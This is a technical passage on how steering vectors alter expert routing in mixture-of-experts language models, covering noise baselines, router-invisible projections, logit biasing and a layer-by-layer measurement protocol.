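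The 10% also isn't a direct measure of how many boundary gaps are small. A router halfway up the model receives rounding differences from all the layers below, from earlier tokens through attention, and from any experts that have already swapped. Together, these differences can flip a selection even when its gap is fairly wide.

Replay can help separate the causes. While the second engine uses the recorded experts, it can also log which experts its own routers would have chosen. Disagreements between that log and the recording cannot come from expert swaps in earlier layers. Also giving both engines' routers the same recorded input would isolate the effect of the router's arithmetic alone.

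### Flip rates from quantisation and batch size

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which disturbs the activations much more than changing the order of additions does. *What Broke & Why* compared Qwen3-30B-A3B in BF16 with a version using 4-bit weights. The top-ranked expert changed in 31% of cases (about 22% to 40% in individual layers), and the top eight changed in 87%. The router weights were identical in both versions, so the flips came entirely from errors in the router's input.

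The 87% may include some cases that are not selection flips. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which gives the same results, describes the 87% as expert sets that changed "in at least one position". If "position" means rank, two selected experts swapping ranks would count as a change.

Flips on this scale are harmful by themselves. *EAC-MoE* (2025) ran quantised versions of Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE-16B with the original models' selection scores, which improved perplexity. Running the original models with the quantised versions' scores made perplexity worse.

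A limited search found no measurement of how often routing flips when only the batch size changes. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested gpt-oss-20b with varying batch context and found an average of 3.8 distinct outputs across five repeats, but it did not log which experts ran.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) has a suitable design, but it used a small dense model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has no experts to select, so it counted changes in the most probable next token. It ran each sequence twice alone and then once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs agreed at all 32,640 positions. Batching changed the top token at 62 positions (0.19%), and in every case the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Using the same design to record selected experts in an MoE model would supply the missing baseline for selection flips.

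| Source | Model | What differed | What changed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | inference and training engines | selected set | about 10% |
| *What Broke & Why* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4-bit or BF16 weights | top eight experts, possibly including order | 87% |
| Xin | about 25 million parameters | division of work, after 16 training steps | selected set | 0.06–0.10% |
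| *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* | Qwen2.5-0.5B (dense) | batch of 1 or 32 | most probable next token | 0.19% |

The rates vary too widely for a published figure to replace a baseline measured on the experiment's own setup. The 10% from Ma and colleagues would be far too high for a steering experiment that uses one engine, and probably too low for one that compares a quantised steered model with an unquantised original.

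### Measuring the baseline for a steering experiment

The baseline requires at least three runs of the unsteered model on the same fixed text. Otherwise, each run would generate its own tokens, and the runs would soon diverge and their expert selections would no longer be comparable.

1. Run the model and record the selected set for every token in every layer.
2. Run it again with nothing changed. Any flips show that the setup itself is not reproducible.
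3. Run it again with every difference that the steered run will have, apart from the vector. This includes the batch size, the engine and the precision, as well as the steering code with its strength set to zero, because a hook can make the software use different kernels.
4. For each layer, compute the share of tokens whose set differs between the first and third runs. This is the baseline p₀.
5. Compute the same share between the first run and the steered run, p₁. The effect of steering is the excess, p₁ − p₀.

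With one byte per expert number, the selections in Qwen3-30B-A3B take up 384 bytes per token, or 38 megabytes for 100,000 tokens.

The baseline, like the gaps, should be reported layer by layer. *Variational Routing* (2026) perturbed a model with small amounts of noise and found that expert selections were least stable in the first two layers and in several groups of later ones.

In a fully reproducible setup, p₀ may be zero, but some of the flips in the steered run can still be noise, because any added vector, even a router-invisible one, changes how later sums round. Xin's experiments controlled for this by changing a single weight by the smallest amount that the number format allows. In a steering experiment, one can change one entry of the residual stream in the same way, at the layer where the vector is added. An arbitrarily short vector is not a suitable substitute, because rounding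 may erase it. The resulting flips give a baseline for rounding noise.

The excess counts the additional flips under the conditions of the experiment, but it can understate what the vector would do without noise. For small independent shifts that follow normal distributions centred on zero, the flip rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the shifts, and their variances add. If p_s is the rate from the vector alone, then

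p₁² = p₀² + p_s²

With a baseline of 3% and a steered rate of 5%, the excess is 2 percentage points, although the vector alone would flip 4%.

The direction of the flips also helps distinguish steering from noise. A fixed steering vector consistently favours particular experts, and there is no reason to expect noise to do so. Jin and colleagues compute a score that can detect this difference. For each layer, they calculate the share of a response's selections that goes to each expert, then take half the sum of the absolute differences between two runs. They average the result over layers. If expert B replaces expert C on one token and C replaces B on another, the two flips cancel, while repeated flips towards C add up. They use the score to exclude from training the responses whose two runs disagree most. For steering, it could reveal a systematic change even when the flip rate is barely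 above the baseline. The score needs its own baseline because random flips in a short text won't cancel exactly.

### Lowering the baseline

Computing the router logits in 32-bit arithmetic removes the exact ties that bfloat16 creates and most of the rounding error in the last step. It does not remove differences already present in the router's input, which alone changed the top-ranked expert in 31% of cases in the quantisation experiment.

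Higher precision therefore helps more when it also covers the path to the router. Washbourne and colleagues use 32-bit arithmetic in both engines for the normalisation, the additions to the residual stream and the router's softmax, among other operations. Together with replay, this reduced the KL divergence between the engines to 0.13 × 10⁻³. The result does not show how far precision alone would lower the flip rate. ZAYA1-8B also has an unusual router, a small neural network that selects one expert, so its figures may not apply to linear routers.

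Kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size can remove the variation, so a change of batch should cause no flips. Xin cites work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who built such kernels. Low-precision formats need a similar precaution. In one 4-bit format, RadixArk scales activations separately for each token, so a token's rounding does not depend on which others share its batch.

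*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids numerical noise from the order of addition by using integers, whose sums are the same in any order. It reports running OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B this way, which makes their expert selections exactly reproducible across machines.

Fixed kernels and integer arithmetic make repeated runs match, but values are still rounded, and adding a steering vector changes the rounding errors. The smallest-change control is therefore still necessary to account for selection flips caused by rounding.

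## Adjusting the vector to preserve or change the selection

If a steering vector changes too many expert selections, one can weaken it for the affected tokens or remove the part that changes the ranking. The same algebra gives the shortest vector that swaps two chosen experts.

The table lists four ways to preserve the selection, from least to most restrictive. It assumes that the vector is added directly to the router input and that the router ranks experts by their logits and weights them with a softmax.

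| Adjustment | Selected set | Gate weights | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap α below each token's critical strength | unchanged | can change | steering strength on tokens near a tie |
| Constrain only the pairs near the boundary | unchanged if no other pair swaps | can change | a few components of the vector |
| Remove the part that changes logit differences | unchanged | unchanged | up to n − 1 directions |
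| Remove everything that changes any logit | unchanged | unchanged | up to n directions |

### Capping the strength

The simplest adjustment gives each token its own strength, such as the smaller of the planned α and 0.9α*. The factor of 0.9 leaves room for rounding error. The layer must first compute the unsteered logits, which takes one extra multiplication by W.

If the planned strength in the running example is 1.5, the cap lowers α to 0.9, below the critical strength of 1.0. The layer still selects A and B, but steering changes their relative weights. Their logits are now 1.55 and 1.68, and A's gate weight has fallen from 0.62 to 0.47.

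Tokens very close to a tie get almost no steering. Using one strength for all tokens would be worse, because it would have to stay below the smallest α* in the whole text. The cap also preserves the expert selection only at the first router after the vector is added.

### Correcting only the pairs that would swap

Instead of weakening the whole vector, one can change only the part that causes the swap. Suppose unselected expert j would overtake selected expert i, and let u = w_j − w_i. The overshoot is

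e = α(u · v) − (z_i − z_j)

and the smallest change to the added vector that brings the two experts back to a tie is to subtract (e / ‖u‖²)u. Subtracting slightly more keeps i ahead.

At strength 1.5 in the example, only C overtakes A. Here u is (−0.6, 0.6, 0) and the overshoot is 0.3, so the correction changes the added vector from (0, 1.5, 1.5) to (0.25, 1.25, 1.5). A and C now tie at 1.875, with B above them and D well below. The correction changes the added vector by a length of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the cap.

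Correcting one pair of experts can push another pair over the boundary, so all pairs must be checked again. If several pairs conflict, a quadratic program can find the smallest correction that satisfies every inequality. The corrected input is then the point closest to the steered input in the region where the layer selects the original set of experts.

This correction differs from token to token. A cruder version for a fixed vector is to find the experts that most often tie in a survey and remove the components of v that change their logits relative to each other. Either expert in a pair may be the selected one, so the differential shift has to be zero, not just negative. Fixing the relative logits of 21 experts removes at most 20 directions and covers all 210 pairs among them, but other pairs can still swap.

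### Projecting out the router's directions

A vector v′ leaves every logit unchanged if Wv′ = 0, which means that v′ is perpendicular to every row of W. The rows span a subspace called the row space. Let Q be a matrix whose columns are an orthonormal basis for this subspace, meaning that they have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Then Qᵀv gives the coordinates of v within the row space, and QQᵀv is the part of v that lies in it. Subtracting that part gives

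v′ = v − QQᵀv = (I − QQᵀ)v

To check that v′ is invisible, multiply by Qᵀ. Since QᵀQ = I, the result is Qᵀv − Qᵀv = 0. Every row of W is a combination of the columns of Q, so every w_i · v′ is zero too. This v′ is also the closest router-invisible vector to v. For any other invisible vector t, the difference v′ − t is perpendicular to QQᵀv, so by Pythagoras

‖v − t‖² = ‖QQᵀv‖² + ‖v′ − t‖²

which is smallest when t = v′.

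In the running example, the rows span the first two coordinates, so (0, 1, 1) becomes (0, 0, 1). Its length falls from 1.41 to 1, a loss of 29%. Scaling the result back to the original length would make the remaining component stronger than it was in v.

In practice, Q comes from a singular value decomposition of W, which gives perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the logits respond to it. Ye and colleagues keep the directions with nonzero singular values. *RARE* applies the same projection to steering vectors. Wᵀ is not a substitute for Q, because the rows of W are generally neither perpendicular nor of length one. Rounding v′ to bfloat16 can change each entry by up to 0.4%, so recomputing Wv′ afterwards is worthwhile.

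The third adjustment in the table builds Q from the centred rows w_i − w̄. A vector v′ perpendicular to all of these rows satisfies w_i · v′ = w̄ · v′ for every expert, so adding it shifts all the logits by the same amount. This keeps one more direction than the full projection does, which is usually a small gain. Sigmoid routers with selection corrections need the full projection.

A threshold on the singular values gives something in between. *MoEEdit* (2026) uses a similar device for editing the weights of MoE models: its projection keeps directions with small eigenvalues as well as those with eigenvalues of exactly zero. For steering, one could remove only the directions to which the logits respond most. If σ is the largest singular value left in, no differential shift can exceed √2 · σ‖v′‖ per unit of strength, so the selection is safe for any token with

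α · √2 · σ‖v′‖ < γ

### Adapting the projection to RMSNorm

If the vector is added before RMSNorm, Q has to be computed from the rows a_i = w_i ⊙ s, which include the gain s. Suppose one router row is (1, 1) and the gains are 1 and 0.2. The vector (1, −1) is perpendicular to the router row, but a_i is (1, 0.2), whose dot product with the vector is 0.8. Ye and colleagues write the logits as the router matrix times the residual stream, without a normalisation step, so their formula needs this change before it applies to the raw residual stream.

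With the right Q, every a_i · v′ is zero, so adding αv′ only multiplies all the logits by the same factor, rms(h) / rms(h + αv′). If the router has no bias, the ranking of experts stays the same, though the gate weights change slightly. For example, adding (0, 0, 1) at strength 0.5 to the residual stream (1, 0, 0) multiplies the logits by 0.89 and lowers A's gate weight from 0.62 to 0.61. When the added vector is perpendicular to the residual stream and a tenth as long, the factor is 0.995.

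Keeping the logits exactly constant also requires rescaling the router-invisible part of the residual stream to its original length after adding αv′. The visible part and the total length are then the same as before the addition, so every logit is unchanged, even in a router with a bias. The rescaling also shrinks whatever else the invisible part contained, and later layers receive that change.

### Counting the directions

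A router with n experts has a row space of at most n dimensions. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128 experts and a width of 2,048, at least 1,920 directions in each router's input space therefore have no effect on its logits. A random vector has only about 6% of its squared length in the row space, so projecting that part out would shorten the vector by about 3%.

The width should come from the model's configuration file, where it is usually called hidden_size, or from the shape of W. It is easy to confuse with the experts' internal width, which is 768 in this model. The table uses the dimensions that Ye and colleagues list for their six models.

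| Model | Width | Experts | Directions invisible to one router, at least | Visible share of a random vector | Directions invisible to all routers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 1,920 | 6.3% | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2,880 | 32 | 2,848 | 1.1% | 2,112 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3,968 | 3.1% | 0 |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 1,984 | 3.1% | 1,024 |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 1,474 | 4.0% | 0 |
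| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 1,984 | 3.1% | 384 |

The last column is the width minus the total number of experts across all MoE layers. The 48 routers of Qwen3-30B-A3B have 6,144 rows between them, three times its width, so there may be no nonzero vector orthogonal to all of them. A projection could remove the components along the rows of 15 routers and still leave at least 128 dimensions.

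Even where a jointly invisible vector exists, it protects later routers only from v itself, not from the responses of attention and the experts. *RARE* deals with this by recording the router input x⁰ in an unsteered run. At selected later layers, it then replaces the steered input x′ with

x⁰ + (I − QQᵀ)(x′ − x⁰)

This keeps only the part of the deviation that does not affect the router logits, so the logits match those of the unsteered run exactly. It requires a second run over the same tokens.

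### How visible a real steering vector is

There are several reasons to expect a steering vector's visible share to exceed n/m, where m is the width. One is how six models use the two parts of the hidden state. Ye and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through each model, then trained probes to predict the top-ranked expert from the visible part or the invisible part alone.

The visible part, which determines the logits, predicted the current layer's expert with about 99% accuracy. The invisible part predicted it with about 67% accuracy, although it has no influence on that choice. The two parts must therefore carry overlapping information, and a difference of means between two kinds of text will probably have components in both.

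Another reason is that router weights tend to be larger in dimensions with large activations, though how much this matters depends on the model and the layer. In the layers that Ye and colleagues list, the correlation between activation size and router weight ranges from 0.46 to 0.87 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 0.11 to 0.63 in GLM-4.5-Air.

Training may explain the overlap. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows that each gradient update to a router row is proportional to the router input that produced it. Under plain gradient descent, a row is therefore its starting value plus a weighted sum of past inputs. A difference of means is also a weighted sum of inputs, so it should overlap with the rows more than a random vector does. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) likewise found that trained routers align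 with the main directions in which hidden states vary. Shuffling or reversing the tokens of a text weakened this alignment and made the routers less confident.

Directions that all tokens share are an exception. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified load-balancing loss, that the router should learn to give such a direction nearly the same effect on every logit. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with a load-balancing loss, the router was less aligned with the shared direction than with the next two. This exception probably doesn't make a typical steering vector much less visible to the router, because taking a difference of means already cancels most of what all tokens share.

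None of these experiments measured the visible share of a steering vector. It is easy to compute for any given v:

visible share = ‖Qᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

If it came to 30%, projection would remove 16% of the vector's length.

The length doesn't measure how much of the intended effect is lost, because experts use the visible directions too. Ahrac and colleagues tested this in OLMoE, one layer at a time, by removing the component along each selected expert's router row from that expert's input. They held the selection and the gate weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, the loss rose by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase for control directions taken from the same experts' weights. Projecting a steering vector should do less damage, because it removes the visible part of only the added vector rather than of the whole input, but it may still remove some of the intended effect.

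How much projection weakens the steering may also depend on the property being steered. Ye and colleagues found that language, token identity and position are mostly in the invisible part, especially in middle layers. When they grouped the tokens of GPT-OSS-20B by the invisible part, a typical cluster contained mostly one repeated token, with 1.1 distinct tokens per ten samples. When they grouped by the visible part, the figure was 4.3, and the clusters contained different words that played a similar role. A vector that changes the output language might therefore lose less of its effect to projection than one that changes the topic, though this is a guess.

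### The shortest vector that swaps two experts

To make unselected expert j overtake selected expert i, an added vector Δ has to satisfy

(w_j − w_i) · Δ > z_i − z_j

A vector of a given length has the largest effect on the left-hand side when it points along w_j − w_i. The shortest vector that brings the two experts level is therefore

Δ = (z_i − z_j)(w_j − w_i) / ‖w_j − w_i‖²

Its length is δ_ij, the distance to the boundary between the two experts. For a vector added before a bias-free RMSNorm, a_i and a_j replace w_i and w_j, and Δ is multiplied by rms(h).

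In the running example, Δ = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) brings A and C to a tie at 0.75, with B at 0.85 and D at 0.35. A slightly larger Δ in the same direction replaces A with C, so the router selects B and C.

The formula accounts for only two experts, so a third can change the result. To replace B with D, the formula gives Δ = (−0.97, 0.16, 0), which puts B and D level at 0.073 but also lowers A to −0.027, below C at 0.054. Slightly beyond the tie, D is ahead of B as intended, but the layer selects both of them and drops A instead.

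Recomputing all n logits after adding Δ shows whether every expert in the intended set scores above every expert outside it. If not, a new Δ can be found by again solving a quadratic program, this time with the inequalities that define the intended set. The vector (−1.1, −0.2, 0) makes the layer select experts A and D, and any vector that does so has a length greater than 1.

Experts other than i and j should interfere less when the router rows are spread out evenly. If all rows have the same length and every pair forms the same angle, j's logit rises by half the lead, i's logit falls by half, and no other logit changes. Real rows are less regular. Ahrac and colleagues trained two versions of a one-billion-parameter model with 64 experts and measured the cosine similarity between router rows in three layers. The average similarity was 0.57 to 0.63 with a load-balancing loss and 0.13 to 0.32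 with a bias-based balancing method. For rows of equal length, more similar directions mean a smaller ‖w_j − w_i‖, so closing the same logit gap takes a longer vector. The gaps may also be smaller in such a model, which would offset this.

Adding a multiple of the target expert's own row does not always get that expert selected. In the example, adding w_C raises C's logit by 1.97 per unit of strength, B's by 2.12 and A's by 2.75, so C never catches up. This problem goes away if all the rows have the same length, because no other logit can then rise faster than the target's.

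Steering a token towards a target expert can change the output substantially in a suitable architecture. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), each expert has a centroid, and steering adds a multiple of the target's centroid to the token's routing position, then normalises the result. Steering towards an expert for words about time raised the probability that the next token was a time word from 0.17 to 0.49. On prompts chosen to suit each category, the relative increase was 191% for time words but only 7% for discourse words.

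### Adding a bias to a router logit

A more direct way to change the selection is to add a constant s to the target expert's logit. The expert is selected once s exceeds the gap between its original logit and the kth highest logit. Because adding s does not change the experts' input at that layer, any change in the layer's output comes from the routing.

For that reason, Athmaram and colleagues chose this method over perturbing the hidden state. For each target, such as religion, they found the expert at each layer that the router most often ranked first on example tokens. They then added a bias of 8 to that expert's logit, in layers 16 to 31 of Qwen3-30B-A3B unless stated otherwise.

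A bias of 8 multiplies the expert's gate weight relative to the other selected experts by e⁸, or about 2,980. This is far more than the expert needs to be selected, and it explains why the promoted expert's gate weight reached 0.96. In the experiment with clock times, a bias of 6 already put the target expert first at every steered layer. Raising the bias to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457, so much of the effect came from the extra weight.

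One experiment varied the religion expert's weight directly to separate the effect of the weight from that of the choice of expert. At a nominal weight of 0.42, typical of a naturally top-ranked expert, religious words became 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At a nominal weight of 0.125, the effect disappeared, even though the model's rescaling raised the expert's actual weight to about 0.27. This is more than twice the most an expert can receive when steering has only just brought it into the selected set.

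Weight alone does not explain the effect either. Forcing in a random expert at the same range of weights never raised the probability of religious words above its normal level. With the full bias, the religion expert had 3.7 times the effect of experts that run equally often and 6.6 times the effect of experts with equally large outputs.

Biasing causes a further problem in models that don't rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to one, because it can change their total weight. In OLMoE, the same bias raised the total weight of the routed experts from about 0.4 to 0.98, and the clock-time experts did not increase the share of digits in the output. When Athmaram and colleagues held the total at its usual level, the share of digits rose from 0.04 to 0.28, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

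Smaller edits to the router scores inflate a promoted expert's weight less. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues set the promoted expert's score just above the highest score for that token. If the expert that originally scored highest would have had a weight of 0.42, it and the promoted expert end up with about 0.3 each. The router is certain to select all the promoted experts as long as there are no more than k of them.

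Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, scale the bias to the standard deviation of each token's logits. Half a standard deviation usually worked best, and they suspect that larger values disrupted the gate weights. Under the null model of independent normal logits, that bias would lift an expert from about 19th place into the top eight of 128. They used it in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B to promote 22 experts that the model favours for mathematics in English. The model's average accuracy on mathematics problems in ten other languages rose from 76.4% to 78.0%. Intervening slightly outside those layers made performance worse.

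One can also avoid the inflation altogether by adding the bias only when ranking the experts and computing the gate weights from the original logits, as bias-based load balancing does. In the running example, a bias of 8 on C's logit gives C a gate weight of 0.999 if the gate weights include the bias, but if the bias affects only the ranking, C replaces B with a weight of 0.35.

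## Checking what steering does to selection in a running model

The router weights and a token's logits determine which expert selections a steering vector changes at the first router it reaches. At later routers, the changes also depend on how the vector affects the outputs of attention and the experts, so measuring them requires running the model with and without steering on identical text and comparing the selections. Comparing the measured selections at the first router with those calculated in advance also tests the code.

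### The protocol in order

1. Fix the text. Every run processes the same tokens, and no run generates its own.
2. Run the unsteered model. For every token and MoE layer, log the router logits, the selected set and the gate weights. At the first steered layer, also log the state to which the vector will be added.
3. Repeat the unsteered run under the conditions of the steered one, which gives the noise baseline.
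4. Run the model with the steering vector, at the planned strength and at several lower ones, and log the same quantities.
5. Do the same with random vectors of equal length, added at the same place.
6. Compare every run with the first one, layer by layer.

The text has to be fixed, as it does for the noise baseline, because each generated token becomes context for the next. When Athmaram and colleagues repeated their experiment with colons and clock times but steered only the first generated token, the share of digits in the next 12 tokens rose from 0.085 to 0.21. It rose to 0.60 when they steered the first four tokens and to 0.79 when they steered every token. A routing difference late in a freely generated text may therefore come from the words already written rather than from the vector.

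A comparison on fixed text can miss states that the steered model reaches in use if the unsteered model wrote the text. Repeating the comparison on text that the steered model wrote, again feeding the same tokens to both models, addresses this.

The random vectors show how many flips any disturbance of that length would cause. Nineteen are enough for a simple test, because a steering vector no different from a random one would have a 1 in 20 chance of flipping more selections than all of them. Athmaram and colleagues used a similar control for their router edits. Their religion experts raised the probability of religious words more than any of 30 random sets of experts did, and the increase was 6.2 times the average for those sets.

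A steering vector v may change expert selection more than random vectors do simply because its router-visible part is longer. To test this, one can draw random vectors whose router-visible part is as long as that of v. Another control is a difference of means computed after shuffling the labels of the two sets of text, then rescaled to the length of v. It points in a direction in which activations naturally vary but is unrelated to the steered property.

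### What to report

The basic figure is the share of tokens whose selected set changed in each layer. It treats one replaced expert the same as eight, so the report also needs the number of experts replaced per set. If S is the unsteered set and S′ the steered one, that number is

r = k − |S ∩ S′|

where |S ∩ S′| counts the experts in both sets. The third figure is the gate weight that moved between experts:

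m = ½ · (sum of |g_i′ − g_i| over all experts)

with a weight of zero for every unselected expert. In the running example, where the vector goes directly into the router input, the three figures look like this:

| Strength | Selected set | Set changed | Experts replaced | Gate weight moved | Weight of the incoming expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A, B | no | 0 of 2 | 0.09 | none |
| 1.5 | B, C | yes | 1 of 2 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

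At strength 0.5, some weight moves from A to B, although the same experts run. The last column shows only the part of the effect that depends on a change in which experts run.

The same average number of replaced experts can result from very different shares of changed sets. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares the selections of two versions of a model, one trained with a fixed eight experts per token and the other with six to ten. When both ran with eight, 7.08% of the selected experts differed, or about 0.57 per set. The share of sets that changed could therefore be anywhere from 7%, if each changed set lost all eight experts, to 57%, if each lost only one. Changes in the top-ranked expert are also worth reporting, because that expert usually has the largest gate weight. In this comparison, it changed for 13.62% of tokens.

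Some papers report Jaccard similarity instead, which divides the number of experts in both sets by the number in either. For sets of equal size,

J = (k − r) / (k + r)

Replacing one expert gives 0.78 when the router selects eight experts and 0.33 when it selects two, so the measure is unsuitable for comparing models that select different numbers of experts.

The first token of a text should have its own row in the results. Li, Zhang and colleagues studied the sources of router logits in four models and found that the first token behaves very differently from all later ones.

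### Checking the first steered layer

If the vector enters at the router input, or between the attention block and the MoE block, you can predict every steered logit from the unsteered logs and the router weights. The exact test then predicts the set of experts selected for each token.

The check should compare predicted and observed flips token by token, because a wrong formula can predict about the right number of flips on the wrong tokens. Suppose that, of 100,000 tokens, the test predicts flips on 4,000 and the run shows flips on 4,010, with 3,970 in common. That leaves 70 disagreements. If rounding caused them, all 70 tokens should have a predicted boundary gap close to zero after steering. Even one disagreement on a token with a wide gap means there is an error other than rounding.

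The logits reveal more than the flips do, since every token provides n of them whether or not its selection changed. Plotting the observed change in each logit against the predicted change should give a straight line with a slope of one. Departures from it point to particular errors:

| Observed change compared with the prediction | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| zero for every expert | the hook is not attached, or it acts after the router has read its input |
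| about twice as large | the hook runs twice |
| correct at some positions and zero at others | the code steers only part of the text, such as the last token |
| too small or too large by a factor that varies with rms(h) | the vector enters on the other side of the normalisation |
| wrong by a different factor for each expert | the gain is missing or applied twice |
| correct order of experts, wrong gate weights | the formula leaves out the common factor from RMSNorm |

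If the vector is added before attention, the prediction must use the recorded change in the residual stream just before the router. Agreement then confirms the router formula but not the position of the hook, which needs a separate check that the recorded state at the injection point changed by exactly αv.

When several layers are steered at once, this test works only at the first steered layer, because every later router also receives the effects of the earlier injections.

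### Why later layers need measurement

Take a vector added once to the residual stream. By the time a later router reads it, the residual stream has changed by

h′ − h = αv + A + M

where A is the total change in the outputs of the attention blocks in between, and M is the same for the MoE layers. The effect on a later router's ranking comes from a_i · (h′ − h), with a_i again the router row times the gain. The part due to αv follows from that router's weights, but A and M depend on how each block responds to its altered input. M also includes the jumps that occur when an earlier layer runs different experts.

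The result depends on where the vector is added. A hook on the input of the MoE block changes only what the router and the experts receive. It does not add v to the residual stream, so steering affects later layers only through the changes in the experts' outputs.

The experts' outputs could strongly affect routing in later layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, split each router logit into the parts contributed by the token embedding and by every earlier attention block and MoE layer. They could do this because the residual stream is the sum of those outputs, all scaled by the same normalisation factor. They measured a component's influence by the variance of its contributions across the experts of the receiving layer, so a component that adds the same amount to every logit has no influence by this measure.

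The method was applied to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B, using the first 32 tokens of passages of web text. The token embedding's influence on routing falls quickly with depth. In OLMoE, beyond the first four layers, earlier MoE layers usually influence a router more than attention blocks do, and the other models show broadly the same pattern. A steering vector that changes which experts run, or what they compute, therefore alters what is usually the largest influence on later routing decisions.

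A few experts influence later routers far more than the rest. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 92 of layer 2 (counting layers from zero) strongly influences routers through the end of the model, while expert 68 of layer 1 mainly affects the next layer. To test whether high variance means high influence, Li and colleagues removed the contribution of each expert in layer 1 of OLMoE from the logits of layers 5, 10 and 15, then measured how far the originally selected experts moved in the ranking. Expert 9 had by far the largest effect in all three layers. Across the experts of layer 1, variance and movement had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.71, so variance is a useful but imperfect guide to influence.

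The same expert also influences later routers through other experts. When they set its output to zero, the influence of layer 4 on later routers largely disappeared as well, because expert 14 of layer 4 depends on it. A log of flips should record which experts entered and left the selection, because losing one of these few experts could change more later selections than dozens of ordinary swaps.

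Ordinary swaps at the selection boundary may have little effect on later layers. Li and colleagues replaced the eighth-ranked expert in OLMoE with the ninth, the tenth or the last of the 64, and the map of influences between layers barely changed. They attribute this to redundancy among the selected experts. But many individual selections could change without visibly altering the map, which averages over many tokens and kept the same pattern even when all 64 experts ran.

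*MoEEdit* directly measures how changes in early layers affect expert selection in later ones, although it edits weights instead of adding a vector. It made 1,000 factual edits to experts in layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-30B-A3B and compared the sets of experts selected before and after. Without its projection step, the average Jaccard similarity between the sets was 0.74 in layers 11–20, 0.73 in layers 21–30 and 0.74 in layers 31–40, which corresponds to about 1.2 of the eight experts being replaced. With the projection, the similarity was 0.87 to 0.90, which corresponds to about half an expert. Ordinary fine-tuning of layer 7 alone replaced between four and five experts.

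The disturbance did not die out over some thirty layers in any of these cases. The edits also changed routing on facts they had not targeted, with almost the same results. Permanent edits to several layers may disturb the model more than one steering vector does, and the figures do not indicate what rate of routing changes to expect from steering.

Projecting out the part of a steering vector that affects the router at the steered layer does not reliably prevent changes in expert selection at later layers, because what remains may affect the next router. Ye and colleagues found that the part of the hidden state that affects the router changes substantially from one layer to the next, while the rest stays fairly stable. They consider it an open question whether the separation between the two parts persists in the model's later behaviour.

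### Separating the vector from earlier flips

A flip at layer 30 can happen because the vector and its effects shifted that router's input, or because earlier layers ran different experts. Replay, which separates these causes when flips come from numerical noise, also works for steering. It requires one more steered run, in which every layer runs the experts recorded in the unsteered run, with gate weights computed from the steered logits. Each layer also logs the set of experts its own router would have selected.

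One such run gives the result for all layers. The override has to cover every token, because flips on earlier tokens would otherwise affect the token of interest through attention.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the selection at layer 30 differs for 1% of tokens between repeated unsteered runs, 9% in the ordinary steered run and 6% in the run with fixed selections. After subtracting the 1% noise, 5 percentage points of the change remain without any earlier flips. Another 3 points appear only when earlier layers can switch experts. The two steered runs should agree at the first steered layer, apart from noise, so comparing them there is another check on the code.

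Fixing the selected sets of experts still lets the gate weights change. Fixing the weights too removes all effects of routing in the earlier layers, leaving only how attention and the same experts respond to a different input. Comparing the two versions shows how much the changes in weights contribute.

One can also reverse the experiment by running the model without the vector but imposing the selections from the steered run. Any change in the output then comes from the choice of experts alone. This effect and the effect of the vector with fixed selections need not add up to the full effect, because an expert can respond differently to a steered input. A large discrepancy means that the vector and the choice of experts interact.

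The output measures should include both next-token probabilities and generated text, because routing can clearly change the model's probabilities in ways that a reader of its output would miss. When Athmaram and colleagues promoted religion experts, the probability of religious words rose to 7.1 times its level with random experts, but was still only 0.8%. Promoting money experts raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random level, yet such words stayed near 1% of the generated text.

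### Flip rate as a function of strength

The natural way to present the results is to plot the share of changed expert sets against steering strength, with one curve for each layer. A limited literature search found no published plot of this kind for a steering vector.

Two papers come close to testing how steering changes expert selection. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to router logits and plots how selection changes with the size of the noise. As the noise grows, more selections change and the Jaccard similarity between the original and disturbed expert sets falls. This noise is only a rough analogue of steering because it has no fixed direction and leaves the experts' input at that layer unchanged.

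*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses an experimental design that suits steering. Its models have an extra routing state that feeds into each router. The experiment stores a router's inputs from an ordinary run, then recomputes only that router with the extra state scaled to 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. At each level, it counts how often the selected pair of experts changes. The changes don't reach later layers, so the count measures the effect on one router alone.

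The stored hidden states and the router formula are enough to compute how expert selection at the first steered layer changes with steering strength, at any number of strengths, without running the model again. Full runs at three or four of those strengths should then match the computed curve.

If the router ranks experts by logits and has no bias, the share of tokens with changed expert sets at the first steered layer can only rise or stay level as the strength increases. This is because a token that has left its original set never returns to it. If the measured share falls by more than the noise allows, either the code is wrong or the router uses a bias or a selection correction. This check does not apply to later layers, where the share is not guaranteed to rise or stay level.

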